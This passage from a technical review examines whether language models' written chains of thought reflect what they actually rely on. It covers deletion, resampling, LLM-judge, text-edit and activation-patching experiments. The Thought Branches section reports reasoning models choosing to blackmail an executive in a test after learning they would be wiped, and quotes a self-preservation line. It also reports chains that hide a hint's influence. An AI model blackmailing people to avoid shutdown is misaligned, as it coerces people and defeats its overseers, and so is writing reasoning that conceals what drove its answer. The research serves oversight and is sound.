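This dependency is real, but it seems to concern phrasing and order. A decision to go step by step implies nothing about the length of a sprint. The filler sentence makes the model more likely to list the facts next, and without it the model starts to plan. The deletion test counts this as a dependency because it compares only the next sentence and doesn't check whether the model would still have reached 540 metres.

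A change of order is unlikely to have mattered much here, because both models solved these problems every time. On a hard problem, the filler sentence could matter more. *ReasoningFlow* would class it as a plan, and a plan can determine which method the model tries and whether it succeeds.

Other questions are also about wording. In one, the model works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes, "Wait, is that right?" That sentence depended on the model's opening words, "Okay, let's see", but most readers chose the discount calculation. Some of the questions that readers got right are about wording too. In one of these, a model wrote "Let me calculate 25% of 16" and then that 16 divided by 4 is 4. When the researchers deleted the first sentence, the model started to multiply 16 by 0.25 instead, which gives the same result.

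This doesn't explain every wrong answer. In a problem about a house, the target sentence was a remark about what a 100% increase means. It depended on the sentence that gave the increase as 150%, which is a real premise, but most participants chose a different sentence. The overall accuracy of 29% therefore reflects both failures to identify premises and failures to guess how a model's phrasing would change. Levy and colleagues labelled each sentence as recall, planning or reasoning but didn't use the labels in their analysis. Reporting accuracy separately for each label would show how much each kind of failure contributed.

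The distinction also affects any score that compares the two graphs. A written argument doesn't need an arrow from "let me break this down" to a fact about sprints. If researchers count such links among the measured dependencies, recall will be low even for an argument that includes every premise the model used.

### Agreement without prediction

The two studies show that readers can agree closely on which steps a text presents as supporting which others, but can be very poor at predicting which steps the model used. We should expect this if the written graph and the internal dependencies are different structures. In *ReasoningFlow*'s own comparison, dependencies measured by masking the model's attention predicted the written edges hardly better than closeness in the text did, which also suggests that the two structures differ.

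The contrast between 0.919 and 29% is less clean than it looks. In one study, the scheme's designers drew every edge in a text and labelled it by type. In the other, members of the public chose one sentence out of four and had to imagine the text without it. The problems came from different sources, and only the second study had a correct answer that didn't depend on the readers' judgment. No group of readers did both tasks on the same texts. A direct test would have readers draw the argument graph for a set of texts and then run the deletion test on the edges they drew.

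The study by Levy and colleagues contains a smaller version of the contrast. On half the questions, a majority of participants chose the same sentence out of four, which would almost never happen if they were guessing independently. Their shared reading of the text was wrong more often than right.

### Models as judges of the written argument

In debate and process supervision, the reader is often another model. Mittal and Arike tested three such models in *C2-Faith* (2026). They took 450 mathematical solutions in which people had marked every step as correct, and in each one they replaced a step near the middle with a plausible rewrite that didn't follow from the steps before it. This broke the solution's validity, which they call "causality". Validity is different from internal dependency, which nobody tested because nobody checked what had produced the original steps.

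In one experiment, the judge saw the text up to the altered step and said whether that step followed. In another, it saw the whole solution and had to find the step that did not follow.

| | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the altered step | 82.7% | 94.7% | 92.0% |
| Rejects the original step | 11.4% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Reports an error in the altered solution | 89.3% | 88.4% | 94.2% |
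| Identifies the right step | 57.6% | 55.8% | 68.0% |
| Reports an error in the intact solution | 54.9% | 49.3% | 40.4% |

False alarms make o4-mini's detections much less useful. If one solution in ten contained an error, o4-mini would flag 9.4 of every 100 solutions correctly and 36.4 wrongly, so only about a fifth of its alarms would be real. Grading each step separately doesn't avoid the problem, because if each step had an independent 10.4% chance of a false alarm, about three quarters of flawless solutions of the median length, 13 steps, would be flagged at least once.

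The altered steps that o4-mini caught contained more mathematical symbols than those it missed. This is discouraging for debates in ordinary prose, where a judge has fewer symbols to check. But all three judges are well behind the best models of late 2026, and Mittal and Arike used only one prompt for each task.

They also deleted steps and asked the judges to rate how complete the reasoning was, from 0 to 4. With 70% of the middle steps deleted, the average ratings were still between 2.9 and 3.3. GPT-4.1, when it could see which steps were missing, gave an average of 2.2. The judges may have filled in the gaps, as readers do with an unstated premise. A judge like this would be a poor check on an argument that omits the step its conclusion most depends on.

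Debates have a more complicated structure, because one statement can attack several others and several can support the same claim. *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues, 2025) used debates in which people had already mapped these relations. It gave four models the statements as a numbered list, without the map, and asked them to rank the statements by strength. The reference ranking came from a formula that gives every statement the same starting weight, then raises it for each supporter and lowers it for each attacker, by amounts that depend on the strength of those statements.

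A rank correlation of 1 means two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. With simple instructions, the models averaged 0.11. The best method, which gave them worked examples that spelled out the relations, raised the average to 0.46 on short online debates and 0.35 on scenes from the play *Twelve Angry Men*. When the models had to list the relations themselves, average F1 ranged from 0.31 without worked examples to 0.71 with them.

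The models also seemed to rely on the order of the conversation. When Sanayei and colleagues rearranged the statements without changing the relations between them, Llama 3 70B's best correlation on the online debates fell from 0.45 to 0.34. A low correlation doesn't always mean the model made a mistake, because the formula ignores how convincing each statement is. A judge that marked down a weak but unchallenged argument would score lower. The four main models date from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

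A model can also check a graph after someone has extracted it. In *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) planted defects in human-drawn argument graphs of 112 short texts, such as a link to a statement that doesn't exist or a set of statements that support each other in a circle. Gemini 3.7 Flash found between 96% and 100% of each kind. But it also objected to 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict changed on 6.2% of the correct graphs when it checked them again. An ordinary program finds all these defects in about a millisecond without false alarms, so there is little reason to use a model for them. The program can't tell whether an arrow matches the meaning of the text, so a reader still has to check that.

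### Models as judges of what mattered

Two studies gave models a task closer to the one Levy's participants failed, which was to judge which steps mattered for the final answer. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro had to say whether each step in a mathematical solution was removable. It was right at most 60% of the time, where guessing would have been right 50% of the time. The researchers also removed steps one at a time for as long as the model could still reach the right answer. Removing the steps Gemini ranked least important first left longer solutions than removing steps in random order. This happened for all five models they studied and on both sets of problems.

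Probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal states instead of its text, identified removable steps at least 80% of the time. This is weaker evidence for checking inside the network than it seems, because the labels came from a method that also used the network's internals. Gemini may have lost points for disagreeing with that method rather than for being wrong about the model. Nikankin and colleagues repeated the probe test with other labels as a control.

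Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, obtained their labels without using internal states. They had a model continue its reasoning many times from just before a step and many times from just after it, and measured how often it reached its original answer:

importance = P(same answer, continuing after the step) − P(same answer, continuing before it)

In one solution to a geometry problem, the model wrote twice that it might have made an error. The two sentences look equally important, but the probability didn't change after the first. After the second, the model found a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%.

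This measure finds turning points but can miss steps the answer needs. If a model would almost always write a step, continuations from before that step will usually include it too, so its measured importance will be close to zero even if the answer is impossible without it. A judge that picked out the essential premises of an argument could therefore still score badly.

Capable models did better than a baseline that used only the frequency of important steps, but they fell well short of the best score that measurement noise allowed. Training a model specifically for the task helped a great deal when the answer was wrong, but much less when it was right. This may be partly because the important step in a wrong solution was often the one that announced the answer, which is easy to spot. An overseer can therefore learn more from the text about where a failed solution went wrong than about what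 a successful one depended on.

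## Experiments that change the text of a step

Researchers can test what a solution depended on by changing its text and checking whether the answer changes. They need no access to the network's internals, only a way to have the model continue a partly written chain of thought. Researchers have cut chains short, introduced errors into steps, deleted steps, and had the model rewrite them. These methods don't always identify the same steps as important.

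### Four tests from 2023

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the tests that most later work builds on. They had a chat model with 175 billion parameters answer multiple-choice questions from eight test sets, writing 100 chains of thought for each question. The chains averaged four sentences. They then changed the chains in four ways:

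| Test | Change to the chain | Possibility it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it after each sentence in turn and ask for the answer | The model had settled on its answer before the chain ended |
| Adding mistakes | Make one sentence false and let the model write the rest again | The model ignores what the chain contains |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the beginning and let the model write the rest again | The exact wording carries hidden information |
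| Filler tokens | Replace the whole chain with dots | Extra tokens help, whatever they contain |

In one algebra question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model multiplied the two figures and correctly answered 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in its reasoning, it calculated 6%, which wasn't an answer option, and chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was slightly closer to 6%.

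For each test set, the researchers plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original chain they kept. They used the area above the curve as a score, where 0 means the answer never changed. With early answering, the score was 0.44 for algebra problems but only 0.02 for easy school science. Questions from a logic exam had the second-highest score, 0.26, although writing a chain raised accuracy on them by only one percentage point. A model's answer can therefore depend on its reasoning even when the reasoning barely improves accuracy. Replacing the chain with dots did not improve accuracy, and paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals. Larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

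Adding a mistake gave a higher score than cutting the chain in all eight test sets. Part of the difference may be chance, because the model chose its words partly at random when it rewrote the rest of the chain and could have reached a different answer even without the mistake. Lanham and colleagues designed each test to rule out one way a chain could be unfaithful, and didn't treat any single test as proof of faithfulness.

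*The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) still uses these tests, to compare chains of thought across languages. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replaces the chain with a single set of three dots, because earlier work had found repeated filler less reliable. It also counts changed answers instead of measuring accuracy. Other researchers have made larger changes to the approach, by testing single steps in much longer chains and by letting the model write its own replacement for a step.

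### Thought Anchors: resampling a step and all that follows

Forcing a model to answer early can hide the importance of a plan. If the model decides on the right method in sentence 13 but finishes the calculation in sentence 41, an answer forced after sentence 13 will still be wrong. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore let the model finish its reasoning. They worked mainly with the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and ten competition mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought. The 20 chains averaged 144 sentences.

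To score a sentence S, they had the model continue from just before S and from just after it, as in Du and colleagues' study, 100 times each, and compared the two sets of final answers:

importance(S) = D_KL[ answers when a different sentence replaces S ‖ answers when S stays ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

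The importance of S is 0 when the distribution of answers is the same with and without it. If the model reaches the right answer half the time without S and 90% of the time with it, and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, the importance of S is about 0.51, using natural logarithms. The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, which reveals little about S, so the formula counts only replacements with a clearly different meaning. A second program checks this by converting the sentences to lists of numbers and comparing them.

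The same runs give a score for a pair of sentences:

importance(S → later sentence) = P(later sentence appears, S kept) − P(later sentence appears, S replaced)

In a problem about page numbers, a plan to count the 4s in the units place raised the probability of the later sentence "Starting with the 4's." by 0.39. The score can also be negative, as when stating a total for the 4s lowered the probability of re-checking them later by 0.22.

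Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt affected the answer more than calculations did, but calculations ranked highest when importance was measured by forcing the model to answer early. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplied five digits by four bits each and got 20, but the correct answer is 19 because the leading digit needs only three bits. In sentence 13 it considered converting the number to decimal instead, and its chance of answering correctly rose sharply. Forcing early answers did not reveal the importance of that sentence.

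The second method uses attention. In a transformer, the type of network behind these models, components called attention heads assign weights that control how much each token draws on earlier tokens. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights over pairs of sentences and looked for heads that concentrated on a few earlier sentences, which they called receiver heads. They scored each sentence by the attention it received through these heads from sentences at least four places later. Sentences expressing plans, doubts or checks scored highest. On a separate set of 32 problems, the model's accuracy was 64.1%. It fell to 27.7% when the researchers disabled the 512 most concentrated of its 1,920 heads, and to 37.3% when they instead disabled mostly random heads in the same layers. The difference between the two conditions was small when they disabled 256 heads.

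Attention weights alone don't establish cause, so the third method blocks attention. The researchers kept the text fixed, prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence, and measured how much the model's predictions changed for the words of each later sentence. This gives a score for every pair of sentences. The method aims to measure direct effects, whereas resampling also picks up effects that pass through sentences in between.

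The methods agree only weakly. The figures are rank correlations averaged over the 20 chains:

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Attention received and resampling | 0.22 |
| Attention received and blocked attention | 0.19 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, all pairs | 0.20 |
| Blocked attention and resampling, sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 |

The results of blocking attention and resampling correlated positively in 19 of the 20 chains. Bogdan and colleagues consider this agreement substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy. But a correlation of 0.20 means that one ranking accounts for only about 4% of the variation in the other. If both methods were used to map which steps in a written argument depend on which, they would often produce different graphs.

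Bogdan and colleagues call the work preliminary. They did not fully account for steps the model could reach by several independent routes, or for its tendency to correct errors. A sentence's position affects how much attention it can receive, and blocking attention puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. When the model rarely writes anything but the original sentence at a given point, few usable replacements remain and the importance score becomes erratic. The results for sentence types also held in a second model, which has 8 billion parameters, for both resampling and attention received.

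### Content that comes back

A model can restore a deleted idea a few sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled until the idea no longer reappeared, and counted how many attempts this took. They then measured the idea's importance using only the runs in which it never reappeared.

They applied this to a test in which an AI assistant learns from company emails that an executive plans to wipe it and is having an affair. Four reasoning models each supplied 20 chains that led to blackmail. With the ordinary importance score, all types of sentence looked about equally important. With the new score, plans had more effect than other sentences, while statements about self-preservation had almost none, between 0.001 and 0.003. The self-preservation statements also disappeared after about one to four attempts. "My survival takes precedence over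 other ethical considerations" had little effect on the decision, though a reader might have taken it for the main premise of the argument.

Macar and colleagues also tested whether artificial text distorts the results. They inserted sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or similar thoughts that might prevent blackmail. Sentences that were handwritten, taken from other models, or taken from the same model in a different context had close to no effect on average. Sentences with the same general meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail entirely. Immediately after the insertion, the model continued as if the sentence weren't there in 11.4% of cases when it had produced the sentence at that point, and in 24.5% to 27.6% of cases when the sentence came from elsewhere. Sentences produced at that point may also be more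 specific than those from elsewhere, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of naturalness. But it does show that a handwritten edit can make an important kind of step look unimportant.

### Falsifying one step and cutting the rest

Two studies from 2026 measure how the effect of a step varies along the chain. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, falsified one step, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and removed everything after it. They measured the model's confidence as the gap between its score for the correct answer and its score for the best wrong one, scaled so that models are comparable:

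NLDD = 100 × (confidence with the original chain − confidence with the altered chain) / |confidence with the original chain|

A value of 50 means confidence halved, and a value above 100 means the model came to rank a wrong answer above the correct one. The study used 100 samples per task, keeping those with correct answers.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
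| School arithmetic | 96.7 | 96.1 | 61.5 |
| Logic puzzles | 20.6 | 84.3 | −52.5 |

Ye and colleagues take Gemma's negative score as a sign that its reasoning on logic puzzles was an after-the-fact justification. But Gemma's confidence changed by half, so it was responding to the text. The edits may also have helped Gemma. One edit changes "Every wumpus is a zumpus" to "No wumpus is a zumpus". If a puzzle says that Sam is a zumpus and asks whether Sam is a wumpus, and the correct answer is no, the altered step makes that answer easier to prove. This can't fully explain the score, since the other two models lost confidence.

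Ye and colleagues also report a "reasoning horizon" at 70–85% of the chain, where altering a step has its largest effect and after which steps matter little. Their table gives a wider range, from step 5 of 8 to step 16 of 16. For two models on the logic puzzles, the effect peaked at the last step, so no steps came after the horizon. These peaks are hard to interpret because the experiment cuts the chain after the altered step. As they acknowledge, a low score may mean that earlier steps were already enough. A high score may come from the missing later steps rather than the error. Cutting the chain after the correct version of the same step would separate these two causes.

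Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for steps written after the model had settled on its answer. Across nine models and seven test sets, they estimated from internal states how probable the correct answer was at each step, and counted the model as committed when the estimate was above 30%. They then checked whether the text had stated the answer yet, and the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps. The most common kind of mismatch, 58.0% of the total, was a step during which the estimate hardly moved. On a question with two possible answers, an undecided model could pass the 30% threshold, though Li and colleagues report stable results for thresholds up to 50%.

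They then tested whether such steps mattered. Cutting the chain at one of them gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting at a random step, and 2.8 points higher than cutting nearby. But in each chain they had picked the step of this type with the highest answer probability, so cutting there should give high accuracy even if the step contributes nothing.

Their replacement test avoids that problem by keeping the rest of the chain. In 1,733 chains, they overwrote one of the flagged steps with text of the same length from another problem. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points, which is indistinguishable from no change. Overwriting a nearby or random step lowered it by 2.0 or 2.1 points. The difference supports their view that the flagged steps contribute less to the answer, but even a random step was nearly always dispensable. Li and colleagues conclude that the model ignores the flagged steps. Another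 explanation is that the chain contains the same information elsewhere. On one set of logic puzzles, where each step depends closely on the last, the same replacement lowered accuracy by 8.8 points.

### Edits with a known correct result

When a step is written in ordinary prose, it is often unclear what the answer should be after the step is edited. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which a fixed rule determines the answer from a written structure, similar to an argument map whose boxes determine its conclusion. In a chemistry task, the model marks each item on a checklist true or false for a student's answer, and the grade is the number of items marked true. In one case, the model marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of those items to false and asked again, it gave a grade of 6.

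Another task uses a short program that adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, the model writes y = 4 and answers 8. If the researchers change the written value to y = 7, a model that follows its own trace should answer 14, while one that reruns the program from the start will still answer 8.

Somov and colleagues tested twelve models on these two tasks and on two kinds of fact-checking. They counted cases in which the answer followed from the structure before the edit but not after it. Averaged over the models in their table, the rate was 18% for chemistry grades, 24% for both checking claims and programs, and 7% for checking statements against tables. The largest model, Qwen3-235B, did worst on programs. Its answer agreed with its original trace 74% of the time, but with both the original trace and the edited one only 16% of the time. A model that can run the program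 itself needs the trace less. An overseer who saw only the unedited traces would have thought the model was relying on them.

Some edits damaged a correct structure and others repaired a wrong one. Models followed the damaging edits more often. The opposite should have happened if they failed to follow edits mainly because they detected false statements. But the repairs came from cases the model had already got wrong, which were probably harder.

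Instructing models to treat the structure as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" had mixed results. With the instruction, the share of cases in which one model was consistent before and after the edit rose from 52% to 63% for chemistry grades but fell from 31% to 21% for checking claims. When the model had to pass its structure to a program that applied the rule, most of the gap disappeared. Somov and colleagues infer that the models had often struggled to apply the rule. However, the program's result always follows from the structure it receives, so this version tests only whether the model copies the edited structure. An overseer could use the same arrangement to ensure that a conclusion follows from a map, but the model might still fill in the map to suit an answer it already had.

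### What a changed answer can mean

Adding a mistake to a step can show that the step influences the model's answer, but not that the model needed the original step. Suppose a model already recognises 97 as prime but also writes that 97 isn't divisible by 7. If a researcher changes this to "97 is divisible by 7", the model may answer that 97 isn't prime, even though deleting the original sentence would not have changed its answer.

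An edit may also change the answer simply by disrupting the text. A false total that contradicts the line above it can make a model start again, and the new attempt may end differently for reasons unrelated to the total. Rewording the step without changing its meaning, as Ye and colleagues did for comparison, helps to detect this. If rewording changes the answer as often as an error does, the content of the step probably isn't responsible.

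A chain can be unfaithful even when the answer depends on its steps. Macar and colleagues took 40 questions in which a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)" made a model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they selected a chain that never mentioned the hint. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model the chain's opening sentences. The more of the chain they supplied, the more often the model chose the hinted answer, and the rise was usually gradual. The answer therefore depended on the written steps, but the hint had influenced which steps the model wrote. A test of single sentences could easily miss an influence spread across many sentences.

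### What an unchanged answer can mean

In the lorry example, the model still answered no after the researcher changed the total from 24 tonnes to 14. The model may never have used the total, or it may have noticed that 18 and 6 don't make 14 and used 24 instead. In the second case, the written arrow from the total to the answer was correct, and the test wrongly rejected it. Such repairs are common. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of change to models' own chains and found that the models usually recovered, often after expressing doubt. Larger models recovered more reliably, and changes early in the chain did more harm. A stronger model may therefore look less dependent on its written reasoning because it is better at correcting errors in it.

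An answer can also have more than one sufficient reason, which is called overdetermination. Suppose a model looks up a bridge for a lorry driver and writes:

- P1: The lorry is 4 tonnes over the bridge's limit.
- P2: The bridge is closed for repairs.
- Answer: No, don't cross.

The prompt contains neither fact, and without them the model would say yes.

| Steps kept | Answer |
|---|---|
| P1 and P2 | no |
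| P1 only | no |
| P2 only | no |
| neither | yes |

Deleting either step alone changes nothing, but deleting both flips the answer. A researcher who deletes one step at a time will therefore find no dependencies and reject both arrows in the written graph, even though both are real. Precision is then 0 for an argument with nothing wrong in it. The deletion test behind Levy and colleagues' quiz for readers misses such dependencies too.

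One remedy is to delete the steps in every possible order and average each step's effect, which gives its Shapley value, a measure from game theory. Here, whichever step is deleted first has no effect and deleting the other flips the answer, so each gets half the credit. The difficulty is the number of runs required. A chain of 144 sentences contains 10,296 pairs, so testing each pair 100 times would take more than a million runs. Testing pairs would still miss an answer with three sufficient reasons.

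Deleting both steps also doesn't show how the model used them. It may have used both, or it may have relied on the weight limit and used the closure only when the limit was missing. The answers in the table would be the same either way, so telling these cases apart requires evidence from inside the network.

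## Experiments inside the network

A researcher with access to the network can change the activations the model computed from a text without changing the text. In the most informative experiments of this kind, the researcher specifies in advance which answer the change should produce.

### Activation patching

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer computes an internal state for every token from the previous layer's states for that token and earlier ones. When the model writes a new word, it has access to its earlier sentences only through these states.

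Activation patching takes three runs:

1. Run the model on one input, the source, and save the state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run it on another input, the base, and record the answer.
3. Run it on the base again, overwrite the state at the chosen place with the saved one, and let the rest of the network compute as usual.

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with addition. The base prompt is "The sum of 27 and 64 is", and the model answers 91. The source prompt uses 18 and 11, which add without a carry. If some part of the network records only whether to carry a one, then copying its state from the source to the base should change 91 to 81. Any other wrong answer would show that the state affects the output, but 81 would also show that it supplies the carry.

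Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention because the new state is one the network produces for some other input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that "activation patching" often means the same thing. Like a single deletion, a single swap can miss a dependence when a second reason would be enough to produce the same answer.

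### Matching a graph to a network

A single swap tests only one state. To say that a whole graph describes a network, a researcher needs a rule that links every node in the graph to something inside the network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides such a rule, building on earlier work by Beckers and Halpern.

The theory treats both the graph and the network as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from its parents. The lorry argument becomes a causal model if C1 = P1 + P2 and the answer is yes whenever C1 is no greater than P3. In the network, the variables are the numbers in its internal states. The researcher assigns each node of the graph its own group of network variables, with no overlap between groups, and a map that translates the group's numbers into the node's value. The graph is an abstraction of the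 network if, for every permitted intervention i,

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here L is the network, H is the graph, and Run gives the final values of all the variables. The map ω translates an intervention on the network into one on the graph, and τ translates the network's final values into the graph's. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same values as making the corresponding intervention on the graph.

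Suppose the base is the original argument, with a total of 24 tonnes, a limit of 20 and the answer no. The source has a 9-tonne lorry with 5 tonnes of cargo, so the total is 14 and the answer is yes. If the researcher copies the state matched to C1 from the source into the base, the answer should become yes, according to the graph. The researcher can also test the graph's missing arrows. If the researcher holds the state for the total at 24 and changes the lorry's weight, the answer should stay the same, because the only written route from the weight to the answer goes through the total. If the answer changes, there is a route that the argument leaves out.

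Real networks rarely match a graph perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the graph predicts. They also need to know where the network represents each node. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement between a network and a graph under every intervention does not necessarily show this. The assignment of nodes to groups supplies that information.

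Geiger and colleagues describe a small, hand-built network that receives two pairs of items and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Two of its units compute max(0, x₁ − x₂) and max(0, x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the items in the first pair. Both units are zero if the items are the same, and otherwise exactly one is positive, so comparing the two units gives the value of the node "the first pair matches".

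Trained networks are less tidy because they spread information over many neurons that also carry other information. In a network trained on the same task, researchers found no set of neurons that matched the node directly. They did find a match after rotating the coordinates of the internal state, which describes the same state along different axes. Their method, distributed alignment search, adjusts the rotation until swaps produce the answers that the graph predicts. This makes the method powerful, but it also means the researcher is fitting the match to the hypothesis.

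### Matchings that fit anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the translation can be any reversible function, almost any network that solves a task can be matched to any algorithm for it. The theorem assumes that different inputs always produce different internal states and that every layer has some state leading to each possible answer. Under the first assumption, the state identifies the input, so a flexible enough translation can compute whatever value the algorithm needs, even if the network never computes it. Under the second, the translation can map that value to a state that yields the required answer.

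The researchers also tried this in practice, using a second neural network as the translation. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name, Juana. The match reached 100% accuracy on untrained language models with random weights. When the researchers allowed only rotations, the match was close to perfect only for the largest model, with 410 million parameters, after it had finished training.

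This is a serious problem for checking written arguments, because a researcher could take any argument a model had written, fit a flexible translation to it and report that the argument described the network.

One response is to allow only simple translations, such as rotations. This restriction would be justified if networks stored concepts along straight directions, as much research on language models assumes. But some networks represent certain things in more complicated ways, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade a translation's simplicity against its accuracy.

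In a different reply, Geiger and colleagues accept that a complicated translation gives real control over the network, and are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense. But they argue that a good explanation should also predict what the system will do in new cases. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by following the two-step method, the child should be able to apply it to pairs of arrows. A contrived translation is unlikely to generalize to new cases. Sutter and colleagues found some support for this reply in their own data. The translation's accuracy was low when they fitted it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another.

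This standard suits an overseer, who wants to know whether the model would let a different lorry cross. A written graph should therefore pass swaps on problems that weren't used to fit the translation, preferably problems of a somewhat different kind. It should also score better than a deliberately wrong graph fitted with equal flexibility.

Even a simple translation can make a network appear to follow a rule it doesn't use. *Parasite Features* tests a rule that no competent model of English follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". A network may have one direction that records the subject's gender and another that controls the verb's number, with no link between them. A learned translation can treat the diagonal between these directions as a single variable. Swapping that variable then turns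 a difference in gender into a change along the number direction, so the verb changes as the false rule predicts. The paper reports finding such a translation in a real model, using a class of maps only slightly more flexible than rotations.

They found the same problem with the carried 1 in addition, which other researchers had proposed as a plausible internal variable. In Llama-3.1-8B, a two-dimensional part of the internal state seemed to control carrying, but removing it only lowered accuracy on two-digit sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. This suggests that ordinary addition hardly uses that part of the state, though the model may have compensated for the loss. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a model relies on a variable.

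The underlying dispute goes back to at least 2024, when, according to *Parasite Features*, Makelov and colleagues described a related illusion in which the direction that distinguishes the inputs has no effect on the output. Wu and colleagues replied that using such a direction doesn't by itself make an intervention misleading.

### Lookup chains with a predicted answer

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane move the whole state from the place where a model wrote one name to the place where it wrote another, without using a fitted translation. Their puzzles determine what the answer should then become.

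Suppose a prompt says that the blen of Dax is Wug, the torp of Wug is Fep, and the torp of Zib is Mip, then asks for the torp of the blen of Dax. The names are invented so that the model can't already know the answer. The model writes "Step 1: Wug" and answers Fep. In a second version of the prompt, the blen of Dax is Zib, so the model writes "Step 1: Zib". The researchers copy the model's internal state from where it wrote Zib and insert it where the model wrote Wug in the first run. If the model uses the content of its first step, its answer should change from Fep to Mip.

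The real puzzles needed between 2 and 6 lookups, or hops, with 50 puzzles of each length. The researchers kept only runs with a correct answer in the required format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B. They counted a step as load-bearing only if the answer changed to the predicted one. These are the main results for Qwen3-4B, with patches at layer 8 of 36:

| Change | Answer becomes the predicted one |
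|---|---|
| Patch the written step | 76.9% |
| Patch a random other position | 11.3% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Edit the written name | 88.2% |

Patching after the model had given its answer never changed the answer. When the inserted name came from an unrelated puzzle, the model gave that name as its answer in only 1–15% of cases, so it was not simply repeating whatever was inserted. Patching at layer 4 gave 78.3%, similar to the result at layer 8, but by layer 20 the effect had disappeared, presumably because the information needed from the step had already reached the later words.

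Most of the written steps therefore influenced the answer through their specific content. The result is stronger evidence of this than a fall in accuracy, which any damage to the network could cause. But the puzzles make reliance on the steps unusually likely, since each lookup depends on the result of the previous one and the model has no other knowledge of the names. With ordinary arguments, a model has more ways to reach its answer without relying on the text it writes.

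The smaller Qwen3-1.7B scored 54.8% overall, falling from 68% at 2 hops to 30% at 6, while Qwen3-4B stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's steps turn into narration as the puzzles get harder. The small model may instead have used the inserted name but then failed one of the remaining lookups. It was already unreliable, producing usable runs for only 120 of the 250 puzzles, and its text-editing score at 6 hops was also below 50%. Reporting, at each length, how often the answer stayed the same and how often it changed to a third name would help distinguish these explanations.

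### Whether text edits overstate reliance

In Qwen3-4B, text editing scored 11.4 points higher than patching on matched items. The answer switched as predicted under text editing alone in 111 cases and under patching alone in 14. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane infer that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its steps, and they advise treating its scores as upper bounds. But the same gap would appear if patching understated reliance, and several features of the experiment suggest that it did.

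The clearest evidence that patching misses some dependences is its 83% score for facts in the prompt. The model can't solve these puzzles without the facts, so a method that detected every dependence should score close to 100%, provided the model can solve the altered puzzle. Patching missed about a sixth of them. Text editing scored 88.2% on the written steps, which patching probably couldn't have matched even if the model had relied on every step. If patching misses written steps at the same rate as facts, dividing its 76.9% score for the steps by 83% gives a corrected figure of about 93%, though the paper puts it at about 96%. True reliance could therefore be higher than the text-editing score.

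Patching one layer also leaves some of the original name in place. After a patch at layer 8, the states below it still represent Wug, and the model can use them when it processes later words. If a name has more tokens than its replacement, part of it may also remain unchanged, because the researchers shortened the patch to fit. Their strict count treats a step as unused when the answer changes to something unexpected, which happened in up to 19% of cases.

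The visibility of an edited word explains less of the gap than it seems to, because earlier text affects the model's later output only through its internal states. Replacing the states for a name at every layer would replace all the information available to later words from that position. If this raised the patching score to about 88%, the gap would come from patching only one layer. If the score stayed near 77%, the paper's interpretation would be much stronger.

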